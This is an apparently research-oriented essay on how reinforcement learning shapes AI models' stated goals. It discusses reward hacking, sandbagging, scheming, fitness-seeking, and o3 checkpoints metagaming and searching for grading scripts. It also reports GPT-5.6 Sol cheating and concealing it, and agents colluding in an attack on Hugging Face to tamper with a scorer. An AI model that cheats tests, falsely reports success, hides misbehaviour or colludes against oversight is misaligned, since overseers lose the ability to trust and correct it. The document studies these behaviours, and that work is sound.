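| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
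| 10 | 53% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 15 | 92% | 1% | 0.001% |

The question was equally rare in all three cases at the start. After ten rounds, it appears in more than half of the attempts in one case and in almost none in another. The right-hand column might describe a grader that also reads the trace and gives lower scores when it mentions checkers. With equal pass rates, the share could drift by chance in small batches, but selection would not push it up or down.

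These numbers assume that the model is retrained after every round and that the pass rates stay fixed. Without retraining, 1.6 percent of the surviving attempts in each new batch would contain the question, however many batches the developers filtered. The assumption of fixed pass rates is less realistic. A model trained only on successful attempts would soon pass most of the tasks it had practised, with or without the question. The increase therefore continues only if new tasks keep arriving on which attempts with the question still pass more often. That advantage may disappear if the question merely accompanied careful work and the model learned to work carefully in all its attempts. Attempts without the question would then catch up, the factor would fall towards 1, and the share of attempts containing the question would level off.

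Selection can also only favour a phrase that occurs during training. A phrase that starts at one in a million attempts would need about 30 rounds to reach half of all attempts. If nothing favoured it, it would occur about five times in the 5.3 million attempts of R1-Zero's training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that treats reinforcement learning as selection among patterns inside a model, argues similarly that many current models probably finish training without some reward hacks that would have earned them reward, because they never tried those hacks. The essay therefore predicts a model's motives from selection together with what it calls implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, including pretraining.

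### The objection that reward only brings out what was there

The formula and the table both start from a model that can already write the phrase. This leads to the main objection to counting reinforcement learning as a third source, which is that it is only elicitation, bringing out an ability or tendency the pretrained model already had. Marks and colleagues say this view is common among some AI developers. For example, a pretrained model can write good code but often writes worse code, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. In the strictest version of this view, finetuning is pure conditioning, a Bayesian reweighting of possibilities the model already represented.

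Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, for example, has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256. The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more problems than its counterpart with reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts.

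Lucky guesses could have inflated the untrained models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they had solved in another benchmark. The untrained model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The untrained models also gave reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. The team concluded that training had made good reasoning more frequent without adding new kinds, and that it had often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

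Others disagree. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting point. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that continued scaling and training through many turns of interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining text, which suggests that later training adds little. However, Donoway and colleagues found the same year that small pretrained models finetuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite both results and say that researchers understand very poorly how far later training only elicits what a model learned in pretraining.

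Some researchers are trying to measure the difference between teaching a model an ability and eliciting one it already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. A change that small can hardly hold a new skill, so the skill was probably there already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. They count the bits needed to encode the training answers one after another with a model that learns as it goes, then subtract the bits needed to encode the same answers with the trained model. The result estimates how much information the model took from the data. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and finds that when training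 elicits an ability rather than teaching it, a few bits from a single example are often enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

This debate is mainly about abilities, and writing "what will the checker accept?" takes no new ability. Even if the objectors are right that reinforcement learning never invents anything, it could still raise the frequency of that question from 1 to 53 percent. Pretraining wouldn't explain the rise, because all three models in the table had the same pretraining. Similarly, dark peppered moths existed before the factories, but soot helps to explain why they became common. Yue and colleagues' finding is also about frequency. The trained models did better on a single attempt because reward had made the successful kinds of reasoning more common.

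The objection would also rule out the prompt as a source. A prompt teaches a model nothing and can only draw on what the weights already make possible, so if bringing something out disqualified a source, the two-source view would be left with only one.

Still, elicitation limits what reward can explain. If the model could already state a goal before it was rewarded, the goal's wording came from text even if its frequency did not. A model that often states a concern about hidden tests will probably do so in a programmer's words. Goals that come from reward therefore need not sound alien, and human-sounding wording does not rule out reward.

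### Whose goal it would be

If reward makes a stated goal more common, the reward may have changed the Assistant persona or something else in the model. The persona selection model leaves this open, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains.

In the operating-system view, at one end of the range, the language model is a neutral simulator. Only the characters it simulates have goals, and later training changes those characters or makes small adjustments, such as adding a content filter. A remark about grades would come from the Assistant, a character that had come to care about grades through training with reward.

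The shoggoth view, named after an alien monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is at the other end. It holds that the language model has its own goals, perhaps inscrutable ones, and uses the Assistant as a mask, so its answer to "what are your goals?" might be part of that mask.

The router view lies in between. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It might learn to keep a stock of characters with different interests and switch between them when it estimates that boredom is likely. The whole system would then promote engagement although none of its characters had that aim. If someone asked the model about its goals, whichever character was speaking could truthfully leave engagement out, so reward would be a source of the behaviour without being a source of any stated goal.

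A router could also affect what a model says. In another of their examples, developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies about what it knows, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. If it switched, no character would be lying, but training would still have produced a false statement about what the model knows.

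Marks and colleagues see reasons to expect training to reuse characters learned from text. These characters are already flexible ways of pursuing aims, and developers mostly reward behaviour that some person could plausibly show. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into different limbs instead of growing new ones. But they also expect that much larger amounts of later training would give goals outside any character more opportunity to form. Such training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not get the impression that their model became a worse guide in that time.

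Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, discussed this last point with the Anthropic team. In the scenario, training on long tasks gradually distorts the Assistant's identity, for example by loosening what "honest" means when honesty gets in the way of finishing a task. A member of the team asked whether the resulting goals belonged to the Assistant or to the language model underneath. Kokotajlo answered that they belonged to the Assistant, but that the distinction was starting to break down because reinforcement learning was making the model quite different from a text predictor. They agreed that he expected something descended from the Assistant to remain, but to resemble no character in the pretraining text, much as a bat's wing no longer looks like the limb it evolved from.

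So Kokotajlo could consistently say that a stated goal was the Assistant's and that reward had produced it. The definition of a source is only about what made the goal common, not which part of the model it belongs to.

### The coin that came up heads

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decided the Assistant's task. Heads meant calculating the probability that two dice add up to seven, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent.

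In earlier tests, the dice problem was among the tasks Sonnet 4.5 preferred most, and the poisoning program was among those it preferred least. The team repeated the experiment with 50 versions, pairing each of five preferred tasks with each of five that the model avoided and swapping which one went with heads. The swap cancelled out any habit of writing "heads", and Sonnet 4.5 still gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability. The pretrained model that Anthropic built it from usually gave each outcome about 50 percent.

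Later training had therefore changed the model's predictions even where it was not speaking as the Assistant, which counts against the idea that a trained model is still purely a predictor of text. Each view can still explain the result, though. On the shoggoth view, the language model has taken on the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that the model has learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer.

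The experiment also can't separate the effect of scores from that of examples to imitate, because it compares a pretrained model with one that has been through all of its later training. The model didn't state a goal either, since it only predicted the result of a coin toss. To provide evidence about reward as a source of goals, the experiment would need to compare two versions of Sonnet 4.5 that differed only in what their graders had rewarded.

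Other observations are also mixed. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the request as though it were part of a data file, much as a pretrained model might. Other researchers have found internal features that exist only after later training, though in one study these made up less than 1 percent of features. Many of these features relate to behaviour such as refusing a request or answering questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether such features extend the Assistant or are something new.

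### Imitating a model that reward has trained

Developers often finetune one model, the student, on the reasoning traces of another, the teacher, which is called distillation. Suppose reinforcement learning has taught the teacher to write "what will the checker accept?" in half of its traces. The student learns from those traces to write the question too, although no grader has ever scored its attempts.

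The student writes the question because its finetuning text contained it, which is imitation. But if the teacher's grader had rewarded something else, the traces would have been different, and so would the student. Reward is therefore an indirect source of the student's statement. The definition counts it as a source only if the student's training text is allowed to change with the teacher's reward, because reward affects the student through that text. It seems clearest to call the student's statement imitation and to record separately that reward shaped the text.

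The case matters in practice because distillation can pass on a great deal. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, could give a student new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher and extend the range of problems the student solved. Distillation could therefore also pass on a goal that reward had made common in the teacher, even if the student's own pretraining had made that goal very rare. So a goal that a model states before its own reinforcement learning begins did not necessarily come from human writing. Ordinary web text raises the same difficulty, since it now includes the output of earlier AI models.

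The selection example also works by imitation, because in each round the model learns from a set of finished attempts. Reward is a source there because the scores decide which of the model's own attempts go into the set. The same finetuning program may therefore carry the influence of reward or not, depending on how someone chose its examples.

### Dispositions that need the right prompt

Training may instil a disposition that appears only when a prompt triggers it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The ability doesn't appear without the password, and the password would do nothing for a model without that training, so the prompt and the training are both sources of the behaviour. Asking what percentage came from each would make no sense.

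The formula for $\pi^*$ allows for such cases because the reward $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt as well as the attempt. Stating a goal might help with programming tasks and make no difference in conversation, so reward would increase the odds of stating it only for programming. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a model, produced by Anthropic researchers, that pursues reward hacking when it writes code but behaves as its developers intended in chat. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that different motives can produce almost identical behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

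Prompts that trigger a goal are still distinguishable from prompts that supply one. Google DeepMind's prompt supplied Gemini's goal of finishing the maths problems, and a model with very different training might have stated the same goal. A password doesn't describe the ability it unlocks, so the ability must come from the weights. Many real prompts partly supply a goal and partly trigger it. A prompt that mentions hidden tests gives the model a reason to talk about passing them, and it may also resemble training tasks on which such talk accompanied high scores.

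Comparing two differently rewarded copies therefore requires more than one kind of prompt. Copies that state quite different goals while writing code could still give the same answers to questions such as "what are your goals?" For the same reason, the o3 checkpoint's answers about its goals are little evidence of whether reward had shaped what it wrote during tasks.

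## Passing tests, finishing tasks and seeking reward as different dispositions

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, has to add a feature to a program and get all the tests to pass. One test keeps failing, so the agent marks it to be skipped and reports that the work is done. Even if comparing copies trained with different rewards showed that reward had caused this behavior, we would not know what the reward had strengthened. The agent might have a habit of skipping hard tests, might be trying to finish the job by any means, or might have worked out that the grader only counts failures. The edit would be the same in each case, but how the agent acted in other circumstances would depend on which explanation was true.

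### Five dispositions that reward could strengthen

A narrow habit ties an action to a kind of situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how it will be scored. Such a model would skip a hard test even when skipping lowered its score.

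Test-passing is a disposition to get the tests to pass by whatever means work. An agent with this disposition might fix the program, hard-code the expected answer for one input, or weaken the test. Unlike an agent acting out of habit, it adapts its actions to make the tests pass.

An agent with a task-completion drive tries to finish its assigned task even when instructions or limits stand in the way. Tests matter to it only as part of the task. For example, it might use a tool it had promised a supervisor not to touch, and then do good work with it.

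An agent that seeks apparent success tries to make its work look good to whoever will see it. It could leave a feature half built if the summary reads well and the user is unlikely to check.

A reward-seeking model changes its behaviour according to what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for a reward model in training, the scoring program of an evaluation, or a monitor that watches the model in use. In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a seemingly stray block of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A model seeking apparent success would have had reason to give an odd number, because the user could easily see that 4 was wrong.

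### Reward hacking and metagaming

Reward hacking is a strategy, so observing it doesn't show which of these dispositions led to it. A model that skips hard tests by habit is reward hacking without seeking reward. A reward-seeker may not hack at all. If it believes that the grader rewards admissions of failure, it will admit that the test failed, and its record will show no hacking. An agent that ignores a request to stop and then completes the work properly has a task-completion drive, but it hasn't hacked anything either.

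Metagaming is reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story, and it can occur without cheating. In one trace that OpenAI published, a late o3 checkpoint had been told not to use code for a calculation. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that somebody might inspect the conversation, and decided to obey. The trace doesn't show whether the checkpoint was seeking reward, because it may have obeyed only to avoid getting caught. GPT-5.5 is a clearer case of metagaming without reward-seeking, because it deliberately made choices that went against the grader.

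A model can also follow its belief about a grader without metagaming. Suppose the user says that a judge will give a prize for the shortest program, and the model writes an unreadable program to win it. The model's reasoning about the judge is not metagaming, because the judge is part of the scenario the user described.

### The failing test in four situations

When the details of the case change, the coding agent's behavior depends on which disposition it has. The table describes an agent that has only one disposition and cannot get the test to pass by ordinary work.

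| Disposition | The test is wrong | Nobody is grading | The user puts honesty above finishing | The agent knows the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of skipping hard tests | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it | Skips it |
| Test-passing | Makes the program satisfy the wrong test | Still gets the test to pass | Still gets the test to pass, but may admit how | Still gets the test to pass, but may admit how |
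| Task-completion drive | Builds the feature and works around the test | Keeps going | Keeps going, even against the instruction | Keeps going |
| Seeking apparent success | Does what will look better to the user | Hides the failure if the user will look | Admits what the user is likely to discover | Admits what someone is likely to discover |
| Reward-seeking | Satisfies the wrong test if it thinks passes count | Depends on whether it believes this | Obeys if it thinks the grader agrees with the user | Admits the failure |

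An agent that did what the user wanted would point out the wrong test, work equally well without a grader, and admit the failure in both of the last two situations. It would look the same as a reward-seeker whenever the grader rewards honesty. Telling them apart requires the user to ask for honesty while the agent believes that the grader rewards passing. When Højmark and colleagues made a model's beliefs about its grader conflict with its beliefs about what its developer wanted, they found that a late o3 checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on the grader.

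Removing the grader is a limited test of whether a model seeks reward, because a reward-seeking model told that its work is ungraded could behave just as it did in training. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that nobody can confidently predict how a reward-seeker would behave once it is doing real work. The model might act as though it were still in training because it cannot rule that out. Developers might also keep training it on the job, in which case they would still be grading its work.

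### Why training may not choose between them

On most programming tasks the tests are correct and the grader checks only whether they pass. All five dispositions can then earn the same score, and when they do, the update gives them the same credit. Which one the agent ends up with then depends on something other than the score. Højmark and colleagues recall an older experiment in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and during training there was no difference between the two.

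Another influence is what the model happens to try early on. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes a feedback loop in which a strategy that the model uses at the start earns reward, so the model uses it more and gets better at it. An equally good strategy that the model rarely tried may never catch up. Two models trained with the same reward could therefore end up reasoning differently, depending on their earlier training.

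Developers can make the scores differ by choosing other tasks, for example by including some wrong tests and rewarding the agent for reporting them. The skipping habit and trying to pass every test would then both lose points. Reward-seeking would still score well, since an agent that works out what the new grader rewards will also report the wrong tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may therefore change only what a model believes about the grader, not its underlying preferences.

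### Whether reward can become a goal

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that we should not assume that trained agents will want reward. He saw reward as shaping an agent's habits of thought. In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At each press, the robot is attending to rubbish and bins, so training strengthens thoughts about them. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because no thought about the button has ever led to reward. Turner allowed that an agent could come to value reward, but he did not expect this by default.

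The argument depends on the robot's history. A language model can already write about graders before anyone rewards it. If its attempts score better when they mention the grader, Turner's account implies that training will strengthen thoughts about the grader. This removes the reason to expect such thoughts to play no part, though it does not make reward the model's main goal.

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described "reward-on-the-episode seekers", AIs that value some part of the reward process for its own sake and try to get as much of it as possible on the current episode. He contrasted them with AIs that directly pursue whatever the reward was measuring, such as working programs, and with AIs that have learned some other goal that happened to score well.

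In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that the category of reward-seekers is too narrow, and that anyone who finds them plausible should also find a wider family of "fitness-seekers" plausible. Fitness-seekers pursue whatever leads training to keep their way of thinking, or something close to it. Mallen's reasons are that such a goal is simple and useful across every kind of task, and that it needs no further reasoning about what the reward is for. The family excludes rote patterns such as writing in the answer to a faulty test.

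One member of the family seeks the return on a single action. In reinforcement learning, the return at step $t$ adds up the rewards that come afterwards, usually giving less weight to the more distant ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than one. If the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models, and $\gamma$ is one, every action has the same return as the whole episode. An agent that cared only about its current action would then behave like one that cared about the episode. The two agents could differ if the developers also scored intermediate steps and $\gamma$ were below one, because an action might then gain a small reward immediately but lose a larger one much later.

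A model with another of these dispositions acts to keep that disposition influencing its behavior after release, even when this earns it less reward. Faced with the failing test, the model might admit the failure, even though the grader counts only passes, if it predicted that the developers would release whichever model had the more honest record. Such a model would be hard to notice, so Redwood Research warns that developers who keep removing visible reward-seekers may end up selecting for this disposition.

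The behavior of a reward-on-the-episode seeker also depends on what counts as an episode. If developers reward an agent separately for finding mistakes in its earlier work, the review is its own episode, and a reward-on-the-episode seeker would have an incentive to report that it had skipped the test an hour before. Mallen does not expect real AIs to fit any of these types cleanly, and thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Inoculation prompting, for instance, may allow a well-behaved agent to score nearly as well as a fitness-seeker.

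### When varied tasks favour a general motive

Turner's robot and Carlsmith's reward-seeker could both result from the same kind of training. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training task and never represent reward, however long training went on. The essay uses a toy model to examine when training would instead favour explicit reasoning about reward.

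It sorts attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. In training environment $i$, a share $p_i$ of attempts is reward-seeking. These attempts earn an average score of $s_i$ and the rest earn $\ell_i$, which gives an overall average of

$$p_i\, s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i$$

The essay calls $\ell_i$ the local skill because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may be useless in another. The model assumes that the agent can in principle reach a perfect score whether or not it thinks about reward, and that each skill improves faster the more often the agent uses it. Learning in one environment can carry over to others. But getting better at the task without thinking about reward doesn't improve the attempts in which the agent does think about it, an assumption the essay describes as probably unrealistic.

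In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it helps at the start and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage, if the agent gets better at it quickly enough.

Adding environments changes the contest. Take a case that favours reward-seeking, where the tendency to reason about reward carries over fully between $n$ identical environments and local skills do not carry over at all. If training raises the average score in small steps and all skills are equally easy to learn, then

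$$\frac{dz}{dt} = n\,p(1-p)(s-\ell), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = (1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

where $z$ is the log-odds of $p$, $\lambda$ is the log-odds of $\ell$, and $t$ is the amount of training. Every environment pushes reward-seeking in the same direction, which is why $n$ appears in the first equation. It does not appear in the second because each local skill has to develop by itself. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes a rare pattern spread slowly, as training seldom has a chance to reward it.

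In an invented example, reward-seeking attempts always score 0.8, while attempts that rely on local skill start at 0.5 and improve. Reward-seeking loses its advantage once local skill passes 0.8. If reward-seeking starts at 1 percent of attempts and there is only one environment, its share has barely changed by then. Reaching half of all attempts by that point takes about 120 environments, or about 1,200 if the starting share is 0.1 percent. *Physics of RL* reports the same sort of relationship, with a nearly straight line when the starting share and the number of environments needed are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations with differing environments gave a similar pattern, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and carried over between environments no worse than local skills did.

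The result depends on those conditions. One reader of the essay objected that it leaves out the effort of learning a skill. If reasoning about reward only works when the agent also has the local skill, the agent would do better to keep improving that skill than to reason about reward. The same reader observed that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so carrying over is not enough to define the disposition. Another reader thought that motives specific to a context might make the best strategies easier to find, which would favour habits.

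The essay warns against taking its details too seriously. It proposes experiments on small language models in which researchers could control how much advantage reward-seeking has and measure how far it carries over. The essay's prediction that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely is still a hypothesis. It matters because developers have good reasons to train on as many kinds of task as they can.

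### Reward as an end and as a means

An agent may seek reward for its own sake, which researchers call terminal reward-seeking, or as a means to something else, which they call instrumental reward-seeking. An instrumental reward-seeker might have a long-term goal and try to score well so that training doesn't change that goal, or so that developers release it and it can pursue the goal later. Carlsmith called an AI that does this to gain power a schemer. Højmark and colleagues use a definition that covers both kinds of reward-seeking, since both kinds of agent act on their beliefs about the grader.

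The coding agent would handle its failing test the same way whether it sought reward for its own sake or as a means to a further goal, and it could say "we only care about grade" in either case. Its behavior would differ once scoring well no longer served the further goal. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that uses this difference, in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum. A schemer, which seeks reward to serve a further goal, should hold back because it knows the developers might not release it if it took the offer.

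The AI may not believe the offer, since it might expect the developers to interrupt it and train the behaviour away. Training an AI after it fails such tests could also teach it to distrust the next offer.

Schoen, who worked on the o3 studies, thinks this difficulty already prevents people from classifying a real model. Many people who saw the traces from late in o3's training concluded that the model was only a terminal reward-seeker, and found that reassuring. Schoen replied that nobody could tell what it was. In almost any scenario that touched on reward, the model speculated at length about what its testers wanted it to think, and readers could find support for nearly any motive in that speculation.

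Another researcher objected that a schemer would be unlikely to reveal itself through crude hacks in a test environment, so crude hacking is evidence that a model seeks reward for its own sake. Schoen replied that the hacks carried little risk for a schemer, because developers don't usually delay a release or retrain a model heavily over such behaviour. An agent that began to seek reward for some further purpose might also come to do so by habit, without the purpose appearing in its traces. Schoen did not think that this particular model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, mainly because it was not capable enough. That reason would apply less to a stronger model with the same traces.

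### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

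Cheating here means reward hacking, and a high rate of it does not show which disposition a model has. The cheats that METR describes varied with the task, so a single narrow habit is unlikely to explain them, although a large collection of habits could. A model could have produced them whether it aimed to pass tests, finish tasks or get reward. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the rate may be due to the evaluation.

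METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour and reasoned a good deal about the evaluation environment. An agent that only wanted the tests to pass would have no reason to conceal anything, unless it expected discovery to undo the pass. Concealment fits somewhat better with seeking apparent success, or with a belief that the grader penalises cheating it can see. But METR was testing the model's capabilities more than its inclinations, and assigned it no motive. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, and said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying because it might have learned to avoid detection.

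### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

More evidence about motive comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately were helping each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research investigated and had access to roughly 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning traces. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the activity, and most of the rest came from an internal model that the investigators called highly persistent.

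*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the reasons that the agents gave in their traces for joining. The most common was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, and others for resources they could share. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

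By then the agents had a general way of obtaining the answers. An agent that cared only about having the right answer could have submitted it and stopped. These agents carried on because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject an answer they had clearly got by cheating. Their behaviour therefore followed a belief about the grader, as reward-seeking would predict, but there is no comparison with agents that believed the scorer would accept such an answer. A drive to complete tasks could also explain the effort, if the agents did not regard a task as finished until the scorer accepted it.

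OpenAI put more weight on persistence. Its technical report on the incident, quoted in Reece (2026), described agents that rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and said that some took greater risks as they put in more reasoning effort. This description is close to the definition of a task-completion drive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary written before the investigators published, called the attack a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing goals based on task success. These goals included both succeeding at the current task and repeating the sorts of action that had brought success before. The traces support the general idea, but the agents' preoccupation with the scorer is more specific than a wish to succeed.

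Greenblatt reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs on purpose, so that the others could learn more about the scorer. None of the individual motives explains this well, since an agent seeking reward on its own episode or driven to finish its own task would not do it. The agents may have come to treat the cheating as a joint task, or may have been imitating how people behave in teams. Reece suspects that working together almost convinced them that they could solve what was impossible alone. The reasons in the traces are themselves stated goals, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

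## How stated aims changed during reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3

A finished model's traces cannot show when an aim first appeared, but OpenAI saved checkpoints while training o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) gave the same tests to checkpoints from one stretch of that training and measured how often graders, oversight and reward came up in the traces. This is the closest published study of how such talk develops while a company trains a leading model.

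During this period, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make o3 more capable. It had not yet given the model any safety or alignment training, which can directly teach a model to talk about rules and oversight.

### What comparing checkpoints holds fixed

Two checkpoints from the same run have the same pretraining, so if they also receive the same prompt and the later one writes more about its grade, the training between them must have contributed to the difference. We would learn much less by comparing o3 with another company's model, which would have been trained on different text.

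Comparing an earlier and a later checkpoint from a single run is weaker evidence than comparing two copies trained with different rewards. The additional training might have made the late checkpoint better at noticing artificial scenarios or inclined it to reason at greater length. It had also been trained on many more task prompts, some of which presumably mentioned tests and scores. The study doesn't report whether attempts that mentioned a grader scored better in training than attempts that did not.

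### More talk of tests and oversight

The alignment tests came from earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes that work. In these tests, a model could gain something or avoid a penalty by misbehaving. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked most closely at five of the tests, which they picked for technical reasons rather than as a representative sample.

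| Test | Situation | Does the developer's prompt supply a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking survey | The model fills in a private survey, then has to give a copy to a safety board that can refuse it upgrades | No |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | The model answers questions after learning that a high score will block its release | No |
| Impossible coding task | The model has to fix a software problem that has no solution, and can falsely claim success | No |
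| Log falsification | The model records readings that exceed a limit, and can falsify them to avoid a penalty | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The model plays a repeated game in which deception can raise its score | Yes |

Across the full set of alignment tests, the share of traces that included a statement that the model was in a test of alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The odds of such a statement grew about thirteenfold, which doesn't require a large advantage in each round. In the invented example where the question about the checker gained a factor of 1.6 per round, growth of that size would take between five and six rounds. However, the question in that example helped on the tasks used for training. OpenAI had not trained o3 on alignment tests of this kind, so the habit would have to form on the training tasks and then carry over to the tests.

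The rate of the same remark stayed at zero on OpenAI's internal capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks, so the model had not learned to repeat it everywhere. Metagaming overall rose on both kinds of test. OpenAI also found no significant improvement in the model's ability to tell real transcripts from test transcripts when asked afterwards. This suggests that the model had become more inclined to bring up being tested without getting better at recognising tests.

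Longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention metagaming, doesn't explain the rise either. In the log falsification test, the share of traces with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant.

The prompt still made a large difference. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran two versions of the sandbagging test, both of which told the model it was being evaluated. The model's release would be blocked if it scored above a threshold in the first version, or below that threshold in the second. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, where the model had a possible reason to underperform, so training and the prompt both contributed to the increase. A character learned from text wouldn't explain why the late checkpoint responded to this incentive more than the early one did, although such a character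 might well respond to it.

### Reward as a topic and reward as an aim

Talk of reward comes closer to a stated goal than noticing a test, which a model can do without wanting anything. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that explicit reasoning about reward increased across their environments, and that the model also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed. In the power-seeking survey, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated over the same period and ended close to where it had started.

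However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a follow-up on the same checkpoints, found no clear rise in reward-seeking with training. It used another language model to mark transcripts in which a checkpoint explicitly tried to satisfy a grader, rubric or score. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints did this in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, and their final actions seemed aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Both measures were also roughly flat on the alignment tests. On tasks whose prompts set the grader's preference against that of users or of OpenAI's leadership, the early checkpoint scored higher on both measures.

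On the tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the model searched for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in about a quarter to a third of attempts where it could run commands, and the late checkpoint did so more often. Some of these searches may have been innocent, because the count includes cases where the model came across a grading file while exploring and then read it.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. If o3 considers six theories about what the grader will reward, its trace discusses reward at length, but o3 may never commit to pleasing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that the late checkpoint's long, exploratory reasoning made its aims harder to identify, and describes the automated labels as noisy. The evidence that o3 reasoned more about reward is therefore stronger than the evidence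 that it more often stated reward as its aim.

### Watchers and scoreboards

In the late traces, the model also used odd words for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at the start of the stretch but became more common, and they more often referred to something outside the scenario. In a game, for example, "scoreboard" might ordinarily mean the record of points, but in a late trace it might mean whatever was scoring the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these uses, so a search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed some of the metagaming.

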